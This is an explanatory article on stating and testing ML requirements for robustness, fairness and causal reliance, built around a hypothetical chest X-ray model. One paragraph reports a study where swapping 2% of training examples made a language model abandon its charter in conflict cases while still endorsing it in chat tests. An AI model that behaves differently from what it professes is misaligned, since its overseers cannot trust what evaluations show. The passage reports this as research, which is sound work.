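# How to write and test requirements for robustness, fairness and causal reliance before a machine learning model is released

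## Why a good test score does not settle how a model will behave

Machine learning is a way of building prediction programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer, called its label. Suppose a hospital group wants a model that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its engineers gather past X-rays and label each one "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung" from the radiologist's report. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, often many millions of numbers, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The result is a function that turns any X-ray into a score, and the hospital can flag any X-ray whose score passes a cut-off.

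A model with many parameters can memorise its training examples, so matching their labels is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Engineers therefore set aside a random part of the data before training and measure the finished model on it. This held-out test is the usual basis for saying that a model works and for choosing between models.

### What the held-out test measures

The logic of the test is statistical, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, lay it out clearly. Let $f$ be the model, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a measure of how wrong a prediction is. On $n$ held-out examples the engineers compute the average error:

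$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The people testing a model want to know its expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average error they would see over an unlimited number of new examples from the same population. The error computed on the test set is a sound estimate of this if the test examples played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them.

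Where those conditions hold, the guarantee is strong but narrow. It covers future X-rays from the same hospitals, machines and mix of patients, so it does not extend to X-rays from a machine that the hospital group buys next year.

The guarantee also applies to an average. A model that reads 960 of 1,000 held-out X-rays correctly scores 96%, but its accuracy could be 98% on the 900 adults in the sample and 78% on the 100 children. The average also does not show which features of the image the model relies on, because a correct answer counts the same however the model reached it.

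### Many models, one score

These limits would matter less if a high held-out score left room for only one kind of model. It usually leaves room for a great many. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a paper that first circulated in November 2020, set out this problem under the name of underspecification. A pipeline, meaning the whole procedure that leads from data to finished model, is underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out scores that behave differently elsewhere. In symbols, let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models that the pipeline could produce and $\varepsilon$ a difference in error too small to care about. The set in question is then

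$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

All members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ perform equally well on the held-out test. Which one the engineers get can depend on things nobody would think of as design decisions, such as the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator and so fixes the model's initial parameters and the order in which it meets the examples. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a shorter account for general readers, describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. The pipeline enforces only accurate prediction on held-out data, so anything else the model gets right is the result of luck or some unexamined tendency of the training procedure.

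D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure outside the training data, only one of which comes about this way. In the other, a structural failure, a model does well on the training data by relying on the wrong cue. For example, dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with surgical ink, so ink is correlated with cancer in a collection of skin photographs. A model that treats ink as a sign of cancer will outperform one that uses only the mole, even on the held-out test, because the held-out photographs contain the same ink. The ink is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but that nobody should rely on in use.

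*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) tests models that predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a given numerical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values, so stretching the scale while keeping that order cannot change which one does better. A model with access to every available feature reached an R² of 0.85 on the ordinary test problems, where 1 is perfect prediction, but only 0.23 after the stretching. A model restricted to features that the stretching does not change scored 0.45 both times. Anyone choosing between the two models by their ordinary test scores would have picked the one that predicts worse after the stretching.

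In an underspecified failure, models that rely on different cues fit the data equally well. On an X-ray, a collapsed lung typically shows as a thin line at the lung's edge, with no branching blood vessels visible beyond it. Suppose that these two signs nearly always appear together in the hospital group's data. A model that relies on the line and a model that relies on the missing vessels will get the same held-out score. Their predictions will differ only when a portable machine produces images too blurred to show the line.

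In a structural failure, a model that behaves as wanted scores lower on held-out data, and more training on the same data makes the problem worse, so the engineers have to change the data or what they train the model to do. In an underspecified failure, the engineers may already be able to train a model that behaves well without lowering the score, but they need a second measurement to identify it. A project can have both kinds of failure at once.

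### The retinal camera experiment

The clearest early demonstration of failure caused by underspecification comes from eye screening. Diabetes can damage the retina, and a model can look for the damage in photographs of the back of the eye. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten such models with the same pipeline and data, changing only the random seed. They scored each model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one.

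The ten models scored almost the same on photographs from the camera types in the training data, but their scores spread apart on photographs from a camera type absent from it. The new-camera set's smaller size could not readily explain this spread. Small test sets give noisier scores, and this one held 287 images against 3,712 in the standard test, but noise of that sort would produce so wide a spread only about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007).

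The models also differed in calibration on the new camera, though hardly at all on the familiar ones. Calibration is how closely a model's scores match how often the disease is present. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the eyes that score 0.8 are diseased. Calibration may matter more than the AUC for a clinic that refers every patient above a fixed score, since the clinic could refer quite different numbers of patients depending on which copy of "the same" model it used.

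Some of the ten retinal models did well on new cameras, so the experiment does not show that such models always fail there. But the standard test could not identify which ones would do well, so a team that trains and ships a single model leaves its performance on a new camera to chance. These were also research pipelines, validated only on randomly held-out images, and a medical device would face further checks before reaching the market.

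The same paper reports this pattern outside eye screening too. Fifty general image classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on clean photographs, but their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more on some kinds of blurred or pixelated ones. Larger models first trained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern when only the random seed of the last training stage changed.

### The same problem in newer models

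That work is several years old. Bigger models and broader data seem to have reduced the problem in places since then, but they have not removed it.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports the closest recent counterpart, in speech recognition. It adapted a speech language model six times, again changing only the seed. Every run started from identical parameters, which should have kept the copies similar. On held-out recordings from the training source, the share of words the copies got wrong differed by 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings, it differed by 8.57 points, and the copy with the best held-out score did worst. Roughly doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced the seed's influence on most measures but did not eliminate it. A version with four times the parameters still showed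 the pattern across three seeds, with differences of 0.06 points on the held-out recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice.

How much a model's score varies with the random seed used in training seems to depend on the model. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) repeated the final training stage of four chest X-ray models with three new seeds. Two models' scores barely changed (a standard deviation of 0.001 or less), but the most sensitive model had a standard deviation of 0.014 and averaged 0.579 over the new seeds, compared with 0.616 in the original run. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) collected published standard deviations between retrained copies of medical imaging models, which range from 0.002 to 0.024. Most of those figures come from test sets of fewer than 200 cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect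 the overall variation to be smaller on larger test sets, but think that variation within subgroups of patients may stay substantial.

Arbitrary choices other than the seed can also matter. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) found that financial forecasting models with equal error had learned different functions depending on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training.

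For general-purpose language models, the evidence is less direct because outsiders can rarely retrain the system. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from medical exam questions. On one set of questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had both scored about 84.8% with the images. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 74.9% and o3 only to 82.7%. Newer models have since replaced both. Because the two models came from different companies, this is not underspecification in the strict sense, where one pipeline can produce many different models. But a buyer who compared only the original scores would likewise have missed how differently the models performed without images.

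Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, created this ambiguity deliberately. They gave a language model a fictional job, assigning ships and crews to trade routes, and first trained it on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then trained it on 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When tested on cases where the two motives conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) swapped for ones that favoured profit, that figure dropped to 13%. Yet in routine chat tests, both models knew the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate. Unlike in the retinal experiment, the two models' training examples differed slightly. The result still suggests that when most of the training data are neutral, a few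 examples can change how a model behaves, and an ordinary evaluation can easily miss the change.

### Stating an expectation that a test can break

A held-out test often leaves three kinds of behaviour undetermined. The first is robustness, the ability to keep performing when inputs or conditions change within the operating domain (the conditions, places and people for which the model is meant). The retinal models varied in their robustness to a new camera.

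Fairness concerns how far a model's errors, decisions or scores differ between groups, or between comparable people. D'Amour and Heller report that in a companion experiment on photographs of skin conditions, accuracy for patients with each skin type varied with the seed, while overall accuracy held steady. (Trained laypeople had estimated the skin types from photographs, so some of those labels may be wrong.) The gaps between groups also varied among the six speech models. Error rates for Black speakers, the group that the system served worst, differed by up to 4.68 points across the models.

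A model causally relies on something if changing that thing alone changes the model's output. D'Amour and Heller give the example of models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Arbitrary details of training affected how heavily these models relied on signs of how the hospital operates rather than signs of the patient's physical condition. A model that relies heavily on how the hospital operates could make errors when the hospital reorganises its wards.

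An expectation about how a model should behave does not help much until somebody writes it down in a form that a test could show to be false. "The model should cope with portable machines" is too vague to test, but a set of X-rays from portable machines could disprove the claim that "on X-rays from portable machines, the model flags at least 90% of collapsed lungs." Expectations can also be about something other than accuracy. For example, clinicians expect that, all else equal, a more advanced stage of prostate cancer does not raise a patient's chance of survival. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) plotted the predictions of two models trained on the same records, and both violated that expectation, in different ways.

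A test on inputs chosen or built to check one such expectation is a stress test. Where two models have equal held-out scores, it is stress tests that have to decide between them, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) takes up the formal question of the smallest test that can tell two such candidates apart. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three types, which the X-ray model can illustrate:

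- A stratified test compares performance across parts of the test data. The hospital group could compare the share of collapsed lungs that the model flags in women with the share it flags in men.
- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in one stated way, for instance X-rays from a portable machine that supplied no training images.
- A contrastive test changes one thing in an input and watches the output. The engineers could blank out the hospital's name in the corner of each X-ray and check that the score stays where it was.

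The types of test do not match the three kinds of behaviour one to one. A test stratified by scanner type bears on robustness, while a contrastive test that changes only the sex recorded in a patient's file bears on both fairness and causal reliance. Every type requires someone to have thought of the scanner, the group or the corner of the image beforehand.

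## The parts of a measurable requirement

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that works out what a system is for and writes that down precisely enough for people to build and check the system. Much of its vocabulary comes from "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson that separates three kinds of statement. The University of Waterloo's student glossary, *Terminology*, lists the definitions. A requirement (R) describes the world as people want the machine to make it. Domain knowledge (D) covers facts that hold whatever the machine does, or are "true of the world anyway", as a University of Toronto textbook chapter puts it. A specification (S) describes what the machine should do, in terms engineers can implement directly.

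The engineers have finished this work when they can show that D and S together guarantee R:

$$D, S \models R$$

In the X-ray example, the hospital group wants radiologists to see patients with a collapsed lung quickly (R). The model should flag X-rays and move them to the top of the reading list (S). That helps only if radiologists read from the top of the list and the X-ray machines send their images promptly (D). If the night staff read images in order of arrival, patients will wait as long as before, even if the model does everything in S. Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" for requirements.

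### Why learning makes D the weak point

For conventional software, engineers can often write S as a rule, such as "close the valve if the pressure exceeds a set limit", but a learned model has no such rule. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a model that estimates a helicopter's weight from flight data. No obvious formula connects the inputs to the weight, so the engineers cannot state the right output for a given input. They can only state a statistical expectation, such as an average error below some limit.

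A statistical expectation depends on which inputs the model receives. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows that for a model that answers yes or no, the probability of failure is the expected error $R(f)$, with each wrong answer counted as 1 and each right one as 0. A finished model gives the same answer to the same image every time, so all the probability comes from which images occur in use. Suppose a model flags 95% of large lung collapses and 60% of small ones. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 88% where four in five collapses are large and 77.5% where only half are. The requirement "The model flags at least 85% of collapsed lungs" therefore contains an unstated assumption about the patients.

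Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, looked for such assumptions in a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. They varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of travel, and found that the car failed to brake properly for some children, for some people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. They count a failure against the system only if it happens inside the operating domain. Nobody had defined that domain clearly enough to tell whether it included extreme fog. Knauss (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, says more generally that engineers can test robustness only if somebody has stated the context in which they expect the model to work.

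Engineers can also make the machine check part of D. The helicopter component must report whether its inputs lie inside the operating domain, so that other parts of the aircraft can disregard its estimate when the inputs are outside it. This check covers only the conditions that somebody listed.

All this applies equally to a model that a team buys ready-made. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) points out that even a pre-trained model takes on requirements from the system around it, and that testing may show some of those requirements to be unrealistic.

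### What a usable statement contains

To be testable, a requirement needs eight parts:

- the operating domain that it covers
- the population, meaning the people or cases that count
- the property, such as robustness to a new scanner
- the measure, meaning the quantity that testers will calculate
- the threshold that this quantity has to meet
- the confidence demanded, meaning how sure the testers must be that the true value meets the threshold, since a sample gives only an estimate
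- the test data, including where they come from and who labels them
- what happens on failure, and who decides

A real product for the same task provides examples of most of these parts. EFAI PNXXR, from the Taiwanese company Ever Fortune.AI, flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and Innolitics hosts a copy of the summary that supported its US clearance in 2022. The population is patients aged 22 or older. The operating domain is the posteroanterior view, in which the beam passes from back to front. This excludes most bedside X-rays, because portable scanners normally send the beam from front to back. The measures are sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the software doesn't flag). For each, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to exceed 0.8. The test data were 800 X-rays from four institutions, labeled by a majority of three radiologists.

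The product passed easily, with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.98, but the criterion applied to all the X-rays together. Specificity was 0.99 on scanners from each of three manufacturers, and 0.81 on a mixed group that included Canon, Fujifilm, GE and Philips. The interval for the mixed group ran from 0.66 to 0.91, so the group would have failed the same criterion on its own. That may reflect too few cases as much as poor performance. The summary describes performance as consistent across all subgroups, but a hospital with GE scanners learns little from the pass.

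Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, gives a more compact, formal version, in which a specification consists of an evaluation dataset, a set of measures and a threshold for each. Because testers see only a sample, a pass is always a judgement under uncertainty. Alenezi calls a test procedure sound at level $\delta$ if

$$\Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{the model falls short}) \le \delta$$

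Requiring 95% one-sided confidence sets $\delta$ at 0.05, so a model that falls short should pass no more than one time in twenty. This version does not specify the operating domain separately, so the test relies on the evaluation dataset to represent it. Alenezi adds that the data and thresholds must be updated as the environment changes.

### Where a threshold comes from

The threshold is often the hardest part of a requirement to justify. One way to set it is to start from an accident people want to prevent and work out how often the model may fail. Pai does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Pilots should see the signs anyway, so an earlier safety assessment rated the loss of the warning as a minor hazard, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of one in a thousand per flight hour. After dividing that allowance among the system's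 possible faults, and assuming two signs per flight, the assessment allowed the model component to miss up to 2 signs in 10,000.

The model gets 12 images in which to find each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least six. A sign therefore goes unreported only if the model misses it in seven or more. If $p$ is the chance of a miss on one image and misses are independent, then

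$$\Pr(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i} (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This stays within the budget as long as $p$ is below about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, so the model needs a sensitivity of at least 0.9 per image. That is a fairly mild requirement for the model, even though the requirement for the whole system is strict, because the model has 12 chances at detection.

The derivation also shows how such a figure can mislead. Consecutive images of one sign look much alike, so a model that misses the sign in one will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, the model misses the sign in all 12 images or in none, so a miss rate of 10% per image means missing one sign in ten, or 500 times the budget. Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption fails, but says it serves only to set the requirements, which testers must check on realistic image sequences. This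 answers the problem only if the tests include the limit on missed signs as well as the limit per image, and Pai's list contains both. Pai also leaves false alarms for later work, and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

Another common source is the performance of the people or system that the model will replace. This supports the modest claim that patients will be no worse off than they are now. A summary that the US Food and Drug Administration published for a similar product from the Korean company VUNO (FDA (2024)) sets the bar at an AUC above 0.95, the same as for the earlier product used as a comparison. VUNO's product scored 0.988 on 716 scans, and the earlier one had scored 0.989 on a different set of 613. One set may have had easier cases, so these scores don't show which product is better. If each new product takes its bar from the one before, developers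 can keep using 0.95 without ever checking whether it is good enough for patients.

Matching radiologists' error rate is also not enough, because equal error rates can hide large differences in harm. A model could miss no more collapsed lungs than radiologists do and still miss the most dangerous ones. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) criticise average scores because they count all failures equally, even though a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian does far more harm than one that fails to recognise a can.

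A team that uses a legal figure does not have to defend its own, but the law does not always supply one. The US regulation for this kind of X-ray software, which Innolitics also reproduces, requires enough test cases from important subsets to give each its own estimate and confidence interval. It sets no minimum sensitivity, so the 0.8 in Ever Fortune's summary must have come from elsewhere. A legal figure may also not suit the task. US employment guidelines generally treat a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Applied to the X-ray model, that rule would allow a sensitivity of 0.72 for women and 0.90 for men, so the model could miss 18 more of every hundred cases in women than in men. An organisation that meets a legal figure has complied with the rule, but its model may still not be good enough.

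A cost calculation is most useful where a threshold trades one kind of error against another. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence (the share of X-rays that show a collapsed lung), $c_m$ the cost of a missed case and $c_f$ the cost of a false flag. The expected cost per X-ray is then

$$\pi\,(1-\text{sensitivity})\,c_m + (1-\pi)\,(1-\text{specificity})\,c_f$$

With a prevalence of 5%, 1,000 X-rays include 50 collapsed lungs. If a lower cut-off raised sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.90 and reduced specificity from 0.95 to 0.90, the model would on average catch 2.5 more cases and produce 47.5 more false flags. The change is worth making if a missed case does more harm than 19 false flags.

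To do the calculation, people have to state how bad each error is, which is useful in itself, but the result is only as good as their estimates. The harm from a false flag may not be constant. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, mention alarm fatigue as a reason to limit false positives, since staff who see too many alarms may stop responding. The total also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. A model that serves a small group badly can still have the lowest total harm, so a fairness requirement needs some other justification.

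Only the harm analysis starts from R, so it is the best first choice when a team knows enough to do it. The other three are useful for checking the result.

### Why teams find this hard

Many teams do not seem to get as far as discussing thresholds. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people who work on AI projects across 23 countries. Many initially confused fairness with accuracy. When asked for an example of a fairness concern, one answered that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". Most described no formal technique for promoting fairness beyond looking at the data, and teams often prioritized deadlines and missing features over fairness.

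Interviews with 26 volunteers cannot show how common these problems are. However, the recruitment messages did not mention fairness, which should have kept people with a strong interest in it from dominating the sample. Answers improved after the interviewers explained the term, so part of the difficulty may be vocabulary.

Boufaied and colleagues cite a vague requirement from earlier literature that a loan system must treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. They object that developers cannot tell how to measure this. Read literally, the requirement would also stop a lender from considering income and credit history, which the same paper counts as legitimate grounds for a decision. Trying to define a measure for it would probably have exposed this problem.

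Alenezi cites research by Habibullah and colleagues that found qualities such as fairness lack agreed definitions and scales. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) defines fairness requirements as explicit, context-dependent and verifiable statements, but describes their use as fragmented across organisations. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) aims to help engineers write unambiguous fairness requirements, but it is a position paper about work in progress, and its method has not yet been tested.

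Teams sometimes leave out requirements that are easy to state. For example, a patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained models on UK health records to predict the risk over each period from one to ten years, and checked whether the predictions obeyed this rule. Logistic regression and random forests broke it at least once for around 20% of patients. Neural networks and XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, broke it for over 99%. The random forests had the fewest violations but also the lowest AUC at five years, so choosing the model with the highest AUC would have ruled them out. Giunchiglia and colleagues say that these errors would probably do little harm. They argue that teams should write requirements before collecting data and revise them as they learn more.

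Much of the recent help with writing requirements concerns their wording. In FRET, a free tool from NASA, engineers write each requirement in a restricted form of English with fixed fields, such as the condition that triggers it, the component responsible and the required response. The tool then translates the sentence into formal logic. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) added a field for probability. The extended language could express a wide range of the 334 requirements it was tried on, which came from research papers, public repositories and an industrial project.

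Mavridou and colleagues put the probability after the condition, so that it limits only the response. For the X-ray model, this gives "if an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, the model flags it with probability at least 0.95". With the probability first, the requirement would be "with probability at least 0.95, if an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, the model flags it". At a prevalence of 5%, a model that never flags anything satisfies this second version, because 95% of X-rays show no collapsed lung, and in logic an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its condition is false.

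A template like this removes ambiguity but covers only some of the eight parts. FRET has no fields for test data, confidence or what happens on failure. Its formulas are meant for tools that analyse a mathematical model of a system or monitor the system as it runs. To find out before release whether an image classifier meets its requirement, somebody still has to collect and label the images.

### Three requirements for the X-ray model

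The X-ray model and its numbers are invented. The hospital group plans to use the model on adults, and 5% of their chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. Radiologists will still read every image. The model flags any image that scores above a cut-off called the alert threshold.

Staff have three wishes. The model should cope with portable scanners, it should work as well for women as for men, and it should respond to the lung and not to the treatment. The last of these is about chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to let trapped air out. A drain is a known shortcut, because a patient who has one has usually had the diagnosis already. After some discussion, the wishes become:

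- R1: On images from portable scanners, the model's sensitivity is at least 0.85.
- R2: The model's sensitivity for women is no more than 5 percentage points below its sensitivity for men.
- R3: Adding a chest drain to an image, or removing one, moves at most 2% of cases across the alert threshold.

In symbols, let $f(X)$ be the score for image $X$, $t$ the alert threshold, $Y=1$ a collapsed lung, and $X'$ the same image with the drain added or removed:

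$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{R1:}\quad & \Pr\big(f(X) > t \mid Y=1,\ \text{portable}\big) \ge 0.85\\
\text{R2:}\quad & \Pr\big(f(X) > t \mid Y=1,\ \text{man}\big) - \Pr\big(f(X) > t \mid Y=1,\ \text{woman}\big) \le 0.05\\
\text{R3:}\quad & \Pr\big(f(X) \text{ and } f(X') \text{ fall on different sides of } t\big) \le 0.02
\end{aligned}
$$

The full statements, with all eight parts, look like this:

| Part | R1 | R2 | R3 |
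|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | The group's hospitals, portable scanners | The group's hospitals, all scanners | The group's hospitals, all scanners |
| Population | Adults with a collapsed lung | Women and men with a collapsed lung | Adults with or without a collapsed lung |
| Property | Robustness | Fairness | Causal reliance |
| Measure | Sensitivity | Men's sensitivity minus women's | Share of cases that cross the alert threshold |
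| Threshold | At least 0.85 | At most 5 points | At most 2% |
| Confidence | 95%, one-sided | 95%, one-sided | 95%, one-sided |
| Test data | Portable X-rays kept out of training, labelled by radiologists | X-rays of both sexes kept out of training, labelled by radiologists | Pairs of images that differ only in the drain |
| On failure | No use on portable scanners | No release until the group has reviewed the cause | No release until the group has reviewed the cause |

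The group based the 0.85 on a harm analysis. Because radiologists read every image, a missed flag means a longer wait rather than a missed diagnosis, so the group can accept a lower figure than it would for a model working alone. The group's clinicians chose the 5 points and the 2% by judgement, and these figures are less well justified.

The confidence is one-sided because only a sensitivity below the required value is a problem. For R1, the testers calculate a lower confidence limit for the sensitivity and compare it with 0.85, so a measured sensitivity of 0.86 on a small test set would fail.

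A model that flags every X-ray would meet all three requirements. Its sensitivity would be perfect for everyone, and no drain could move a case across the threshold. The hospital group therefore keeps a separate limit on false flags, which it checks with the ordinary held-out test. It also fixes the alert threshold before any testing starts, so that the engineers can't lower it to pass R1 and then raise it to pass the limit on false flags.

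## Using the history of the data to find what must be tested

Each of the hospital group's three requirements covers one factor that might skew the model's predictions: the portable scanner, the patient's sex or the chest drain. A model could pick up on countless other things in an X-ray, too many to test. One way to narrow the search is to study the data's provenance, the record of where the data came from, how people selected, measured and labelled them, and who those people were. Shortcuts often enter a dataset during collection, so an account of the collection can point to them before anyone trains a model.

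### Five questions to ask of a dataset

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give a six-step procedure for medical images. It starts with gathering enough background to "reconstruct the full story of the dataset" and ends with a diagram of what caused what. Most of what they ask for fits under five questions, which also work for other kinds of data:

- Who or what did the collectors include, and who or what did they leave out?
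- Which instrument recorded each example, and with what settings?
- Who labelled it, and what else did they know?
- What had people already done to the patient or object before the recording?
- What differs at the place of use?

The analyst should answer the first four questions separately for positive and negative examples. If the answers differ, the model may be able to use the difference as a shortcut, and the team needs a contrastive test that changes only the suspected cue. If the data differ from the conditions where the model will be used, the team needs a shifted test. If a group of people or cases is rare in the data, the team needs a stratified test, and probably more data before it can run one.

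Castro and colleagues give the example of a model that outlines brain tumours. Its training scans come from a high-resolution research scanner and mostly show older patients, but hospitals will use it with weaker scanners on patients of other ages. The model might therefore perform worse because of the lower image quality or because brains and tumours vary with age. A team should test these two possibilities separately, because a single test on ordinary hospital scans would not show which difference had caused a drop in performance.

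### How collection creates a correlation

A cue can predict a label even though neither causes the other. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe two ways in which this happens. One is confounding, where the cue and the label share a cause:

$$\text{portable scanner} \leftarrow \text{severe illness} \rightarrow \text{collapsed lung}$$

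Staff use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move. If these patients are also more likely to have a collapsed lung, the graininess of a portable image will predict one. If the hospital group then starts using portable scanners for routine checks on healthier patients, the images will be just as grainy, but the correlation will weaken or disappear.

The other is selection, where the cue and the label both affect whether an example gets into the dataset:

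$$\text{pacemaker} \rightarrow \text{image kept} \leftarrow \text{collapsed lung}$$

Suppose that an archive kept X-rays only if they showed a collapsed lung or belonged to a patient with a pacemaker. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have a collapsed lung, 100 have a pacemaker and 5 have both, which is the number expected by chance. The archive then holds 145 images. All 45 without a pacemaker show a collapsed lung, but only 5 of the 100 with a pacemaker do. A model could classify 97% of the archive correctly by checking only for a pacemaker, even though pacemakers and collapsed lungs are unrelated among all 1,000 patients.

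Let $S=1$ mean that an example entered the dataset. The model learns from $P(X, Y \mid S=1)$, but its users need it to work on $P(X, Y)$. Real selection rules are usually less obvious than this one. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror will predict a high rating in that dataset. Castro and colleagues point out that discarding poor images, or balancing the numbers of positive and negative examples, is also selection.

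Both kinds of correlation can change from one place to another, even when the disease and the scanners stay the same, if the mix of patients or the rule for including them is different. As with the inked moles, a held-out test cannot reveal the problem.

The chest drain fits neither diagram, because the disease really does lead to it:

$$\text{collapsed lung} \rightarrow \text{diagnosis} \rightarrow \text{drain}$$

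The model is supposed to help before the drain goes in, which is why the fourth question asks what people had already done.

### Whether the label causes the input

To interpret a difference between two datasets, an analyst also needs to know whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gave an early account of why this matters in machine learning. In an example from *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011), a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image, so a model that predicts the digit from the image infers a cause from its effect.

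To tell whether an image causes its label, Castro and colleagues suggest imagining that somebody had edited the image before anyone assigned the label. If the label could have come out differently, the image causes the label. This is true of a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", made by looking at a photograph of a mole. A biopsy result would stay the same however the photograph was altered, so there the disease causes the image.

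The same distinction applies to text, as two examples from Veitch and colleagues show. A reviewer's opinion of a film, recorded as a star rating, shapes what the reviewer writes, so the label causes the text. When the label is instead whether readers voted a review "helpful", the text causes the label, because readers vote on what the review says.

The causal direction between image and label affects which differences to suspect. Where the disease causes the image, Castro and colleagues advise checking whether the disease is more common at the place of use, or appears differently in the body. Where people label by looking at the image, annotators elsewhere may follow a different policy. A model's score could then fall at a new hospital because the radiologists there use different criteria, and the remedy may be to relabel some of the images. New scanners can cause trouble in both cases. Veitch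 and colleagues prove that the causal direction also determines which statistical pattern a model should show if it ignores a cue.

Labels taken from radiology reports, like the hospital group's, are harder to classify. The radiologist looked at the image but may also have known the results of the patient's blood tests or earlier scans. A report might mention a collapsed lung because the patient is being treated for one, even if the lung has since re-expanded and the image shows little except the drain. The model would then learn from a label that describes the patient's history.

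### Four shortcuts and the facts behind them

Dermatologists often ink suspicious moles, which suggests a contrastive test for models trained on their images. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, ran this test on a model already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed the same 130 moles, 107 benign and 23 melanomas, with and without ink. The model correctly cleared 84.1% of the benign moles without ink and 45.8% with ink, a difference of 41 false alarms.

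Since only the ink changed, this is strong evidence that the model relied on it. Winkler and colleagues suggest the reason may be that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training data, but they did not show this. Cropping the marked photographs to the mole raised the figure to 97.2%, higher than for the unmarked originals. The surrounding skin may have caused errors in other ways too, or the closer view may have helped.

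Many public X-rays of collapsed lungs show patients who had already been treated with a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tested a model on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health. The model's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Patients without a drain most need to be flagged, because an untreated collapse can be fatal.

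*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in models trained on CheXpert, a different collection. The AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images raised both figures but narrowed the gap only from about 0.10 to 0.08, so more data of the same kind did little to remove the problem.

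A stratified test like this shows which patients the model serves badly, but it does not prove that the drain is responsible. Collapsed lungs with a drain might be easier to see for some other reason. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found more direct evidence: its models gave higher scores to images with a drain even when the images were labelled as having no collapsed lung. However, some of those patients may have been recovering from one. Settling the question takes pairs of images that differ only in the drain, which R3 requires.

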